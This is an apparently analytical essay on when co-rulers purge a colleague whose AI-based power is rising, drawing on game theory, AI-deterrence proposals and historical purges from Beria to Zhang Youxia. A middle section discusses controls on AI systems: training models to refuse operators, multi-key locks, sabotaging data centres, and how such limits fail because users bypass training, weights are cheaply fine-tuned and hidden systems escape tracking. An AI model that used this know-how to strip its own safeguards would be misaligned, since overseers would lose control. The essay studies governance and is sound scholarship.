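Ruler 1 is in a better position than Paine's ruler because its strength is growing. If it arms ruler 2 only as fast as its own AI improves, each ruler's odds of winning a fight stay the same and neither has a reason to strike. Handing over a large force at once as a gesture of goodwill would be much riskier.

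Whether ruler 1 would agree to joint control also depends on timing. *Accessing the State* argues that institutions restrain leaders only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and that leaders accept such limits mostly when they are weak on taking power. The rulers should therefore set up joint control before anyone knows whose AI will pull ahead, since only the fear of a purge can make ruler 1 negotiate once it leads.

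### Costly promises

*Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, begins with costly signals, which are actions that make a promise believable because of what the sender loses or could lose by taking them. These signals differ in when the loss occurs and whether the sender can avoid it by keeping the promise.

| Signal | When the cost falls | How ruler 1 might use it |
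|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens later | Shut down a profitable laboratory |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | Pay every year for guards that ruler 2 chooses |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Swear an oath before its own officers |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Place chips where ruler 2 can destroy them |

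The first two kinds don't work here. In the paper's model, one state may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival sees only the signal before deciding whether to attack. An aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an attack, because it plans to dominate everyone afterwards, so it will accept any loss that a restrained state would accept to send the signal. Tying hands works in the basic version of the model only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain.

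A rising ruler can gain a great deal by breaking a promise of restraint. Suppose ruler 1 promises to keep taking 0.42 of each year's revenue, but could dictate terms and take 0.76 once its chance of winning reached 0.7. At a discount factor of 0.95, the extra 0.34 a year is worth 6.8 years of the regime's entire revenue, or about sixteen years of ruler 1's own share, which is more than most rulers would give up to keep a promise.

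The change in power creates two further difficulties. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the first the power-shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial after the shift. If AI multiplied the regime's revenue by ten, a deposit equal to 6.8 years of today's revenue would cover only a tenth of what ruler 1 could gain. The second is that embarrassment before its officers would matter less to ruler 1 if it no longer needed them.

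The other is the type-shift problem. Ruler 1 may sincerely want to share power now but change its mind once it no longer has to. Its past conduct is little evidence of what it would do then, because it has never been in that position. Even if a signal revealed ruler 1's present intentions perfectly, ruler 2 would still be unsure of its future ones.

Still, ruler 2 does not need to be certain that ruler 1 will keep its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that modest reassurance may be enough for states, since a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it. How much reassurance ruler 2 needs depends on what happens to it if ruler 1 breaks the promise. In the example, ruler 2 gets an expected 0.48 by striking and 0.58 if ruler 1 keeps the promise.

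| What ruler 1 does if it breaks the promise | Ruler 2's share | Confidence ruler 2 needs in order to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only what it could win by force | 0.44 | 29% |
| Dictates terms | 0.24 | 71% |
| Removes ruler 2 | 0 | 83% |

States are usually nearer the top of this table and co-rulers nearer the bottom. A measure that reassured a foreign government might therefore be far too weak to reassure a co-ruler.

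Reducible costs suit co-rulers best. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a state could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the state broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. Co-rulers would not need a foreign country, because ruler 1 could keep the chips on an army base where ruler 2 could destroy them. If only ruler 1 held the encryption keys, ruler 2 could not use the chips, so the arrangement would let ruler 2 punish an attack without giving ruler 2 much more power to launch one.

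Even a small threat of this kind could keep the peace. Suppose ruler 1's chance of winning still rises to 0.7, but a purge next year would destroy 26 percent of later revenue instead of 20, because ruler 2's side would wreck the chips. Ruler 1 could then expect to take only 0.7 × 0.74 = 0.52 of that revenue by force. That leaves up to 0.48 for ruler 2, just enough to make ruler 2 wait.

The arrangement is weakest just after ruler 2's arrest, when ruler 2's officers might prefer to hand over the chips intact and keep their jobs. An automatic trigger could solve this, and *Demonstrating Restraint* cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. If one party complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a trigger can go off by mistake, and somebody who wanted to ruin ruler 1 could fake evidence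 to set it off. Ruler 1 might also have other chips that nobody knows about.

### Restraint built into the machines

Ruler 1 could try to make betrayal impossible instead of attaching a penalty to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this a foreclosure guarantee. One way to do this would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that describes how an AI system should behave, and then train the system to follow that document even against its operator's orders. A related proposal is AI that obeys treaties. For co-rulers, the equivalent would be an AI system that refuses to help arrest a council member unless the whole council has voted for the arrest.

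Such a promise would not depend on ruler 1's later mood, which makes it more attractive than any signal. But it needs several things that nobody can yet guarantee:

- The training has to hold. Users still find ways to make AI systems do what their developers have forbidden.
- It has to stay in place. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove much of this training cheaply, and ruler 1 would have that access.
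- There must be no other system. Ruler 2 can examine the model it is shown, but it would have to track most of the country's computing power to rule out a hidden one.
- The next generation has to inherit the limit. A model that refuses to arrest anyone could still help to design a successor that doesn't refuse, or an ordinary drone with no limits at all.

Limits built into hardware might be harder to remove. Researchers have proposed chips that enforce agreed rules about what people may run on them, but these could take several years to develop, and a purge crisis might last only months.

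Another idea, which *Demonstrating Restraint* takes from Eric Drexler, is to build weapons that can only defend, firing only after they detect an attack. But each side would be tempted to propose a test for "attack" that it secretly knew how to fool. A limit on location is easier to agree on, since the weapon only has to detect where it is. For example, ruler 1's drones could be built so that they cannot fly over the compound where ruler 2 lives. This would protect ruler 2 against the drones but not against other threats, such as a bribed cook.

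Locks with several keys may be the most practical version. The American armed forces fit nuclear weapons with locks that prevent unauthorised use. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that these locks restrain individuals but not the military as a whole, so they are of limited use for reassuring another state. Co-rulers want to restrain individuals, so such locks suit them better. If the strongest AI system ran only when all three rulers had entered their codes, none of them could use it against the others.

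Each ruler's code would also help protect its holder from being purged, because arresting the holder could disable the system. But any ruler could paralyse the regime by withholding a code. The three codes would also be useless if ruler 1's engineers built the lock and left themselves a way around it, so ruler 2 would want its own engineers to help build it from the start.

### Disabling the AI and sparing the ruler

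If ruler 1 can't bind itself, the others might sabotage its machines instead of purging it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter any state from trying.

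In a 2025 RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to attack first to stop a technology. They also doubted that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's project. Co-rulers may find sabotage easier, since they can send soldiers to a data centre in their own capital. But a hidden copy of the software would survive, and ruler 1 could start again once it found more chips.

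Ruler 2 has a reason to sabotage ruler 1's AI. Suppose the sabotage permanently stops the AI's growth, leaves ruler 1's chance of winning at 0.4, and lets the two rulers split the saving from peace equally. Both then do better than in a purge if the sabotage destroys less than about 17 percent of later revenue.

Because sabotage is less destructive than a purge, ruler 2 would also use it on weaker evidence. When ruler 2 suspected a hidden jump of 0.4 and made the offers itself, it purged ruler 1 only if it thought the jump was more than 62.5 percent likely. If sabotage destroyed 5 percent of later revenue and reliably prevented the jump, ruler 2 would order it when the jump seemed about 11 percent likely. Most sabotage at that threshold would hit a ruler with no hidden jump. Ruler 1 would survive these mistakes, but they would give it good reason to hide its next data centre.

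If the other rulers disable ruler 1's AI, ruler 1 may not believe that it is safe. A state that loses its data centres still has its territory, its army and perhaps its nuclear weapons, but a co-ruler's AI may be most of the force it has. Ruler 1 can't tell whether the others want to stop a training run or are on their way to arrest it. It has also lost the growth that made waiting worthwhile, so it may immediately use any forces that still obey it.

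An announced confiscation would avoid the midnight confusion, but it could still start a war if it took too much. Suppose the others want to take enough of ruler 1's force to cut its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.1. Ruler 2 could then take 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year, leaving ruler 1 at most 0.28. Ruler 1 is now the declining ruler, and no one can credibly promise to treat it well. It can expect 0.32 by fighting before the confiscation, so it fights. The others can avoid this only if they leave it at least a 0.15 chance of winning, or a higher chance if it expects prison instead of a smaller share.

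The others should therefore stop the growth and leave most of the existing force alone. In the council of three, ruler 3 has its own reason to insist on this. Suppose ruler 1 had 5 units of power and the others destroyed 3 of them. The powers would then be 2, 4 and 3. All three rulers would stay, because none would have a majority and every pair would still distrust each other. But if the others destroyed more than 4 units, ruler 2 would hold over half of the remaining power and could expel both colleagues. Ruler 1 has little reason to believe ruler 2's promise of safety, but it can count on ruler 3's fear of being left alone with ruler 2.

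## Past purges of rising co-rulers, and one that did not happen

No ruler has openly purged a colleague over AI, so the historical cases involve people whose power came from police forces, militias and party offices. In June 1953 the Soviet leaders arrested their colleague Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief. In June 1934 Hitler turned on Ernst Röhm and other leaders of the SA, the Nazi Party's militia, and had them shot. In April 2023 the two generals who ruled Sudan, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, went to war with each other. Stalin's colleagues, by contrast, had a written warning about him in 1923 and 1924 and left him in office.

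| | Beria, 1953 | Röhm, 1934 | Hemedti, 2023 | Stalin, 1923–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was his power growing? | Yes, quickly | Very fast in 1933, much less by June 1934 | Yes, for ten years | Yes, steadily |
| Did the others expect more growth? | Probably | The army did | Only if he kept his force separate | Some did, for a time |
| What could he promise? | To give up the police | To leave defence to the army, which he did promise | To merge his force into the army | To resign, which he offered |
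| Was there an advantage in striking first? | Very large | Large | Large | Small |
| What happened afterwards? | The victors removed one another without killing | Hitler and the SS gained, and the army later lost | Nobody has won | Stalin had most of his colleagues killed |

Beria's arrest fits the idea of a preventive purge best. Röhm's killing fits it worst, because Hitler, who ordered it, was not losing power relative to him. Historians of these events have not relied on Powell's model, so applying it to them is an extension of the model.

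### Beria in 1953

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within days Beria merged the secret police and the ordinary police into one ministry under himself and became a first deputy to the new premier, Georgy Malenkov. He commanded the internal troops, supervised the atomic bomb project and supplied his colleagues' bodyguards. He had run Stalin's police for years and knew which death warrants each of them had signed.

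Beria's influence kept growing that spring. He persuaded the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, to replace the party leader in Ukraine. Timofei Strokach, a police chief in Lviv, said later that Beria's ministry had ordered him to collect information on local party officials, and that Beria dismissed him for telling the party.

The others' expectations are harder to establish. Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he warned Malenkov that Beria was sharpening his knives, but Khrushchev won the struggle and had good reason to present it as self-defence. Malenkov's notes for the meeting of 26 June are better evidence, because he wrote them before the outcome. In them he complained that enemies had wanted to place the police above the party and the government, and he proposed taking the ministry away from Beria and making him minister for the oil industry.

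Malenkov had therefore considered something close to the confiscation that rulers 2 and 3 might try on ruler 1. The notes do not explain why the leaders arrested Beria instead. A possible reason is that Beria had run the police until that afternoon, so even as oil minister he would still have had troops willing to obey him that night. He could also hardly have trusted colleagues who had just disarmed him.

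The plot against Beria succeeded because it surprised him. His own men guarded the Kremlin, so the plotters turned to the army. Marshal Georgy Zhukov and a group of officers waited in a nearby room, came in at Malenkov's signal, and held Beria until they could drive him past the guards after dark. Army tanks moved into Moscow. If one of the plotters had warned Beria the day before, he could probably have arrested them all.

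Whoever moved first had such a large advantage that the arrest may have been preemptive. Khrushchev's side claimed that Beria was about to seize power. Historians have found no good evidence that he planned to, but the plotters could still have believed it. Either a preventive motive or fear of an imminent attack would have given them reason to arrest him, and no surviving document lets us tell the two apart.

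The main rival explanation for Beria's arrest is that his colleagues opposed his policies. He had pushed through a large amnesty, relaxed Moscow's hold on the non-Russian republics and argued against building socialism in East Germany by force. Amy Knight's 1993 biography gives these disputes a good deal of weight and describes how the East German uprising of 17 June helped Khrushchev win over the others. The uprising explains the timing of the arrest better than it explains why they arrested Beria when they could have simply outvoted him. They apparently feared him more than his policies, since they went on releasing prisoners from the camps after his arrest.

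From his cell, Beria begged his former colleagues to send him anywhere and give him the smallest job. An offer to leave the police might have been worth something to them in May, but by July they had already taken the police from him. A court sentenced him and six of his subordinates to death in December, and executioners shot all seven the same day.

Under the coalition model, we would expect the victors to turn on each other next, and they did, though slowly. In 1954 they first made the secret police a separate agency again, the KGB, and put it under closer party control, so that none of them inherited all of Beria's organization. Khrushchev used the party apparatus to push Malenkov out of the premiership in 1955. In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev, and he survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee, whose members Zhukov helped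 fly to Moscow. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, who had shown that he could decide a leadership struggle.

None of these later losers was killed for losing. Malenkov was sent to Kazakhstan to manage a power station. A declining ruler has much less reason to strike first when he expects to lose his job rather than his life, so by sparing their rivals the victors made their own later quarrels less dangerous.

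### Röhm in 1934

The SA grew from fewer than half a million men when Hitler took office in January 1933 to about three million a year later, partly because it absorbed a veterans' organisation. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. Röhm wanted the SA to become the core of a new mass army, and in February 1934 he proposed that it take over national defence and leave the professional soldiers to train its recruits.

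To the army, the SA was a typical rising ruler. The generals still had better weapons and training, but each year of SA growth would have reduced that advantage.

Röhm also promised, in an agreement Hitler had him sign with the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, on 28 February, that only the army would bear arms for the nation. Viktor Lutze, one of Röhm's officers, reported that Röhm was soon insulting Hitler in front of them and calling the agreement worthless. The generals could uphold the agreement only by force, which they were trying to avoid.

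The case for prevention weakens after that. By June the SA was no longer growing as it had in 1933. Röhm had sent the whole SA on leave for July and gone to a lakeside hotel at Bad Wiessee for his health, which suggests that he was not preparing a coup. Ian Kershaw, in the first volume of his biography of Hitler (1998), also finds that Röhm was not planning one.

Hitler faced a deadline because President Paul von Hindenburg was dying and Hitler needed the army's consent to succeed him. On 21 June Blomberg warned Hitler that the president would declare martial law unless the unrest stopped. Hermann Göring and Heinrich Himmler were supplying reports of an SA uprising, much of which they had invented. Himmler's SS was formally part of the SA until Hitler made it independent three weeks after the killings.

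Hitler may have come to believe some of the reports, especially after stormtroopers rioted in Munich on the night of 29 June. He flew there, drove to the hotel and arrested Röhm in his bedroom. A law passed on 3 July declared the killings legal as self-defence by the state. The official motive was preemptive, but Hitler's own associates had fabricated the evidence for it.

If the SA had stopped growing, the generals would have had less to fear, but Hitler would still have needed their support before Hindenburg died. Hitler was already the strongest man in the regime, and Röhm was his subordinate. The purge killed at least 85 people, including the former chancellor Kurt von Schleicher and Hitler's old party rival Gregor Strasser, neither of whom commanded a growing force. Old grudges explain their deaths better than any shift in power does.

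The army lent weapons and transport, and accepted the murder of two of its own generals. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over his powers and every soldier swore an oath to Hitler personally. In 1938 he used two scandals, one based on false testimony, to remove Blomberg and the army's commander, and then took command of the armed forces himself. The generals, who had been in ruler 3's position, helped a colleague destroy the rival they feared most without asking what would restrain him once that rival was gone.

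### Burhan and Hemedti in 2023

Sudan's former dictator, Omar al-Bashir, set up the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013 from militias that had fought for him in Darfur, and came to use the RSF as a counterweight to the army. In 2019 Burhan, who led the army, and Hemedti, who led the RSF, joined in overthrowing him. In 2021 they carried out a second coup together, against the civilians they were sharing power with. Hemedti had his own income from gold and his own links abroad. By the army's count, the RSF had about 120,000 people just before the war, nearly 40,000 of them recruits.

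In December 2022 both men signed an agreement to return power to civilians, which required the RSF to join the army. They left the timetable for later. The army wanted the merger complete in about two years and the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime, because Hemedti was willing to answer to a civilian head of state but not to Burhan. Mediators postponed the final signing twice in early April 2023.

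Burhan and Hemedti each had reason to think that the other's timetable for the merger would leave him weaker. The quick merger Burhan wanted would have taken away Hemedti's independent force while Hemedti could still fight. The slow one Hemedti wanted would have given him a decade to recruit, and Burhan could not be sure that the merger would ever take place.

A calculation for a slow shift in power illustrates how much the dispute could matter. Suppose Burhan and Hemedti had equal chances of winning a war in 2023, a war would destroy a fifth of all later revenue, the discount factor was 0.95, and Burhan would be certain to win once the merger was complete. These are the earlier illustrative values, not estimates for Sudan. Hemedti could then expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 years' revenue from fighting at once.

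- With a two-year merger, he could get at most 1.95 years' revenue before it ended. Afterwards the army could take 0.8 of each year's revenue by force and so would leave him no more than 0.2, worth another 3.6 today. That makes about 5.6, and he fights.
- With a ten-year merger, he could get up to 8 years' revenue before it ended and another 2.4 afterwards. That makes 10.4, and peace is possible if he receives about 70 percent of the revenue in the meantime.

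So Hemedti could have had good reason to insist on a long timetable even if he meant to keep his word. The calculation also leaves out Burhan's fear that the RSF would grow in those ten years instead of dissolving.

Each side could also expect to gain by moving first. The RSF had fighters stationed near the airport, the presidential palace and army headquarters, where Burhan lived. The army had the aircraft and could bomb the RSF's camps before the fighters there dispersed. Two days before the war, RSF vehicles arrived near an air base at Merowe, north of the capital, and the army called the move illegal. The RSF may have wanted to ground planes that could attack it, but Burhan could equally have seen the move as the start of an attack on him.

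Fighting began in Khartoum on the morning of 15 April. The RSF says that the army surrounded and attacked one of its camps in the south of the city. The army says that the RSF attacked first and tried to seize Burhan at his residence. There isn't enough independent evidence to settle who attacked first. Even if Hemedti struck first, he may have done so to keep a merger from disarming him, or because he expected an attack that week.

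There are other possible explanations for the war. Burhan had brought back Islamist officials from Bashir's government, and the RSF and some civilian politicians accuse those officials of starting the war to stop the transition. Foreign pressure may also have contributed. Governments and mediators were pushing for a signature by a fixed date, which forced the two men to settle a question they had avoided for years.

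The commitment explanation does not easily account for the scale of the destruction. With even odds of winning, a patient ruler who faced losing all his military power should still have preferred peace if he expected a war to destroy more than a third of everything. Researchers estimated that 61,000 people died in Khartoum state in the first fourteen months, and millions fled. The army regained the capital in March 2025, the RSF set up a rival government the following month, and the war continues. Either both men expected a quick victory, which would make misjudgement at least as important as the commitment problem, or each believed that losing power in peacetime would cost him his life.

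No one has won the war yet, so no winning coalition has split. But the army now depends on former Darfur rebels, Islamist battalions and a militia whose commander used to fight for the RSF. If Burhan wins, he will again share the capital with armed partners who want to know when they must disband.

### Stalin in 1923 and 1924

Stalin became the Communist Party's general secretary in April 1922. That winter Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated notes on his possible successors. He said that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not always use it cautiously enough, and on 4 January 1923 he added that the comrades should find a way to remove him from the post. Stephen Kotkin, in *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014), questions whether Lenin dictated these notes. Most historians accept them, and the party's leaders treated them as genuine.

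The leaders could have replaced the official by a vote, without an arrest, and replacing one official would have destroyed almost nothing. By Powell's condition, even a small expected shift in power should then have been enough to justify the replacement.

In the summer of 1923, Stalin's colleagues came close to acting against him. Grigory Zinoviev, who supposedly led the party together with Stalin and Lev Kamenev, complained in a letter to Kamenev that the trio existed only in name and that Stalin was the real dictator. During a holiday at Kislovodsk, Zinoviev and Nikolai Bukharin discussed with others how to bring Stalin's Secretariat under control. In the compromise that followed, Zinoviev, Bukharin and Leon Trotsky received seats on the Orgburo, the committee that handled party appointments, but they hardly ever attended.

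Their second chance came in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, when his widow handed over the notes. Kamenev read them to the Central Committee. Zinoviev said he was glad that Lenin's fears about Stalin had not come true. Stalin offered to resign, but the members kept him. The leaders then had the notes read to groups of congress delegates, with no open debate.

Historians explain this in several ways, and most of the reasons probably worked together.

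Zinoviev and Kamenev feared Trotsky more than Stalin. Trotsky had built the Red Army and still headed the war ministry, and Bolsheviks who knew the history of the French Revolution worried about another Napoleon. So the leaders acted against a rising ruler, but they chose the wrong one. Stalin helped them force Trotsky out of the war ministry in January 1925, which weakened one of his own rivals.

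Stalin's job as general secretary also looked like office work. He drew up agendas and assigned officials to provinces, tasks the famous speakers and writers in the Politburo gladly left to him. In an older account, which the historian Robert Daniels called a circular flow of power, Stalin appointed local secretaries, who chose the congress delegates, who elected the Central Committee, which kept Stalin in office. James Harris has argued more recently that the Secretariat was too overworked to build such a personal machine, and that local secretaries backed Stalin because he protected them from challengers. On either view, his support grew out of routine decisions that were each too small to fight over, as in Svolik's account of how dictators outgrow their allies.

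In his notes, Lenin recalled that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed the seizure of power in 1917, and he also criticised Trotsky and Bukharin. None of the four could use the notes against Stalin, the general secretary, without having them used against himself. The party had also banned organised factions in 1921, so anyone who gathered votes against Stalin risked being accused of splitting it.

Above all, nobody in 1924 expected to die. Bolsheviks who lost an argument lost their posts, and often got new ones. They could tolerate an unpleasant colleague when the worst they expected from waiting was a job in the provinces. Zinoviev and Kamenev openly turned against Stalin at the congress of December 1925, where Kamenev said that Stalin could not unite the party. They lost the main vote by 559 to 65. Bukharin had already helped to expel the people whose votes he needed when he secretly visited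 Kamenev in July 1928 and told him that Stalin would have them all killed.

Of the seven full members of the Politburo elected in June 1924, only Stalin was still alive at the end of 1940. The Soviet state executed Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin and Alexei Rykov. Mikhail Tomsky killed himself as he faced arrest, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico.

The theory predicts a purge only if the declining rulers expect the rising ruler's growth to continue and to hurt them, and in 1924 they mostly did not. But attributing every purge to fear and every missing purge to a lack of fear explains very little unless there is separate evidence of the fear. Zinoviev's letter is such evidence. It shows that he saw the danger in 1923 and dropped the matter, which is closer to a failure of the prediction than simple underestimation would be. The coalition model does no better. It predicts that in a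 group of three the weaker partner will refuse to help the strongest, yet Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin each helped Stalin defeat someone else.

Molotov, Kaganovich, Mikoyan and Voroshilov, who shared power with Beria in 1953, had watched all this as Stalin's allies. They knew what had happened to the rivals who waited to act against Stalin, which may be one reason they had Beria arrested less than four months after Stalin's death.

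### Zhang Youxia in 2026

Much of what historians know about these cases comes from papers that nobody outside the leadership could read at the time. A recent purge in China shows how little outsiders can learn without such papers.

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into General Zhang Youxia and General Liu Zhenli. Zhang was vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and had long seemed to be Xi Jinping's closest military ally, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). The state commission removed both men in August, leaving it with two active members out of seven, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled both in September. The Central Committee's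 communiqué of 29 October confirmed the expulsions and announced the promotion of Zhang Shengmin, the other remaining member, to the Politburo.

The official explanation is corruption and disloyalty. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline, law violations* (2026) reports that the two formed self-serving cliques and took huge bribes in return for promotions. Taking bribes would give Xi a reason to punish them. Forming cliques could mean anything from doing favours for friends to gathering supporters to challenge him.

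Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, studied the careers of 43 officers whom an American government report lists as purged between 2023 and December 2025. He concludes that most of the purges aimed to make the armed forces ready for war by 2027, but thinks a wish to consolidate power is most relevant to Zhang. Xi's own purges had made Zhang relatively stronger, because after the other vice chairman, He Weidong, fell in October 2025, Zhang and Liu were the only commission members left with operational expertise.

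That would give Xi a preventive motive only if he expected Zhang to go on gaining, and there is little sign that he did. Zhang was 75 and had kept his post in 2022 only because Xi ignored the usual age limit. Few of the 43 officers had long-standing ties to Zhang, whereas 18 had some link to He. If Xi had spent those years weakening Zhang in advance, one would expect more of them to have been tied to Zhang than to He. Wuthnow also offers an explanation that involves no plan against Zhang, in which investigators began with junior figures and gradually worked up to him. Zhang had once run the department that bought the army's weapons, where corruption was common.

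*Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* (Tang, 2026) attributes Zhang's fall to a policy dispute. Xi wanted the forces able to invade Taiwan by 2027, while an article by Zhang in November 2025 seemed to put full joint operations closer to 2035. Tang supports this explanation by comparing the army newspaper's editorials on the two vice chairmen. The editorial on He Weidong accused him of losing his beliefs and betraying his loyalty. The one on Zhang left out those charges but accused him of damaging combat capability, from which Tang infers that personal corruption was not the main reason for his fall. Tang also cites an occasion when Zhang stood with his back to Xi as Xi left a parliamentary session as a sign of tension.

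Eight months later the party accused Zhang of taking enormous bribes. The accusation weakens Tang's inference from the missing words, but it does not refute the policy explanation. The party might have added the bribery charge to hide a policy dispute, and Wuthnow allows that official charges may be invented to justify a political purge. Outsiders can therefore find support for almost any motive in the wording of the charges.

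There is even less evidence for more dramatic explanations. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States. Neil Thomas, a specialist in Chinese politics, doubted this, asking how a general could have done so when his calls are monitored and he is accompanied at every meeting (Quillette 2026). MP-IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power* cites analysts who see the arrests as a coup or counter-coup by Xi's faction. If Zhang was about to move against Xi, the purge was preemptive, but no public evidence shows that he was.

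The party's next congress, in the second half of 2027, may also explain Zhang's removal. Analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) think Xi is clearing the way to extend his rule there. Zhang might have had more influence over that decision than at any other time, so removing him beforehand would be preventive in a loose sense. It would also make sense for a leader who did not particularly fear Zhang and only wanted to avoid arguments.

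In October an official of the party's discipline commission told reporters that the leadership had "eliminated serious hidden dangers", a phrase that fits all of these explanations. The Soviet leaders were more specific in 1953, announcing that Beria had been working for foreign intelligence services. Malenkov's notes about the oil ministry became public only decades later.

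## How often rivals in decline strike: wars, nuclear programmes and dictatorships

Historians remember Beria, Röhm, Hemedti and Stalin because their rise had dramatic consequences. They seldom write about a minister whose power grew for a few years and who then retired. Estimating how common preventive purges are therefore requires counting the uneventful cases as well as the famous ones. Researchers have done this for states, and to some extent for dictators and their officers, but not for co-rulers.

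### Wars between states

Preemptive wars are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter (1995) classed only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. He counted a war as preemptive if it began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He argues that leaders often wait, even when waiting is dangerous, because a state that shoots first looks like the aggressor and may lose support abroad. The count depends on his reading of motives, but the share would still be small if he had missed several wars.

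Preventive wars seem to be more common. Of 79 major wars since Napoleon, between 19 and 33 percent were preventive or preemptive, depending on the coding rules, with 29 percent as the best estimate. If Reiter is right, most of these must be preventive. That would fit Fearon's view that preventive motives have mattered more, though the share is far lower than Taylor's claim about every war between the great powers would suggest.

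But these are shares of wars, and ruler 1 needs to know how often a declining rival attacks. Twenty-nine percent of the 79 wars is 23. If those 23 came out of 50 dangerous shifts in power, declining states attacked nearly half the time, but if they came out of 2,000, it was about 1 percent of the time.

Estimating how often declining states attack requires looking at pairs of states in peace as well as in war, as Bell and Johnson (2015) did in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. The theory concerns what leaders expect, while statistics on armies and economies record what happened. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used the forecast as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against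 it.

This is the most direct support for the preventive motive in the data on wars. But it shows the direction of the effect, not its size, and a very small risk can increase and still be very small. The forecasts also come from a statistical model, and leaders may have expected something quite different. A model that learns from past trends would be especially poor at anticipating a sudden breakthrough in AI.

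The rising side's initial strength also seems to matter. *Unfair fights*, another study of states, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising side begins much weaker, and that the approach to equality is not especially dangerous, although it has long been considered so. This is partly because how damaging a war is depends on the balance of power.

Powell's arithmetic gives the same result for co-rulers if purging a weak colleague destroys less revenue than purging a strong one. Suppose both rulers are patient, ruler 1 would have only a 0.1 probability of winning a fight today, and a purge would destroy 5 percent of later revenue if it happened now but 20 percent if it happened next year. Ruler 2 then strikes if it expects ruler 1's probability of winning to rise by more than about 0.08. The threshold was 0.25 when ruler 1 started at 0.4 and a purge destroyed 20 percent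 whenever it happened. A rising ruler may therefore be in most danger early on, provided that the others already believe the forecasts.

### The selection problem

All these figures leave out rulers who held back because they feared an attack. In each of 100 hypothetical councils, one ruler could build an AI system that would overturn the balance of power.

| Colleagues' position | Councils | Does the ruler build? | Do the colleagues purge? |
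|---|---|---|---|
| They would notice and strike, and the ruler knows it | 60 | No | No |
| They would notice and strike, but the ruler doubts it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| They cannot organise a purge | 30 | Yes | No |

Declining rulers would have struck in 70 of the 100 councils. A historian who counted only what happened would find 40 rulers who grew stronger, 10 of them purged, and might conclude that declining rulers strike a quarter of the time. If no ruler had misjudged its colleagues, the threat would have deterred every ruler who faced it, and the historian would find no purges and might think the threat was empty.

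Looking back from the purges misleads in the opposite direction. In this example, every purge followed a ruler's rise, although most rising rulers came to no harm. A successful purge also stops the growth that provoked it, so the victim may never appear very strong in later records. If rulers can build in secret, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory, some purges will hit people who were not building anything.

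Signorino and Tarar (2006) discuss this difficulty in research on deterrence. Each side acts on what it expects the other to do, but researchers usually analyse the results with methods such as logit regression, which relates the chance of an event to a list of separate factors and ignores these expectations. Signorino and Tarar instead use their model of the game as the statistical model, which helps only if the game resembles the one the leaders were playing.

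Another partial remedy is to look for attacks that somebody planned but abandoned. These cases show how often fear of a rising rival does not lead to a strike, though they do not reveal who never started building.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical example of a technology that would suddenly strengthen one side. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without the bomb. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged.

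Actual attacks on nuclear programmes were uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941, most of them during wars already under way. Some had little to do with prevention. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr as part of a campaign against economic targets. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) noted in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only two attacks had taken place in peacetime by January 2012. Israel carried out both, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

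In contrast to these two, Fuhrmann's survey includes about ten pairs of countries in which leaders or officials in one considered attacking the other but held back. The table lists some of them.

| Who considered an attack | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | China | Officials judged the military costs too high, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa | It asked the United States for help and did not get it |
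| India, 1980s | Pakistan | Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but India called it off at the last minute |
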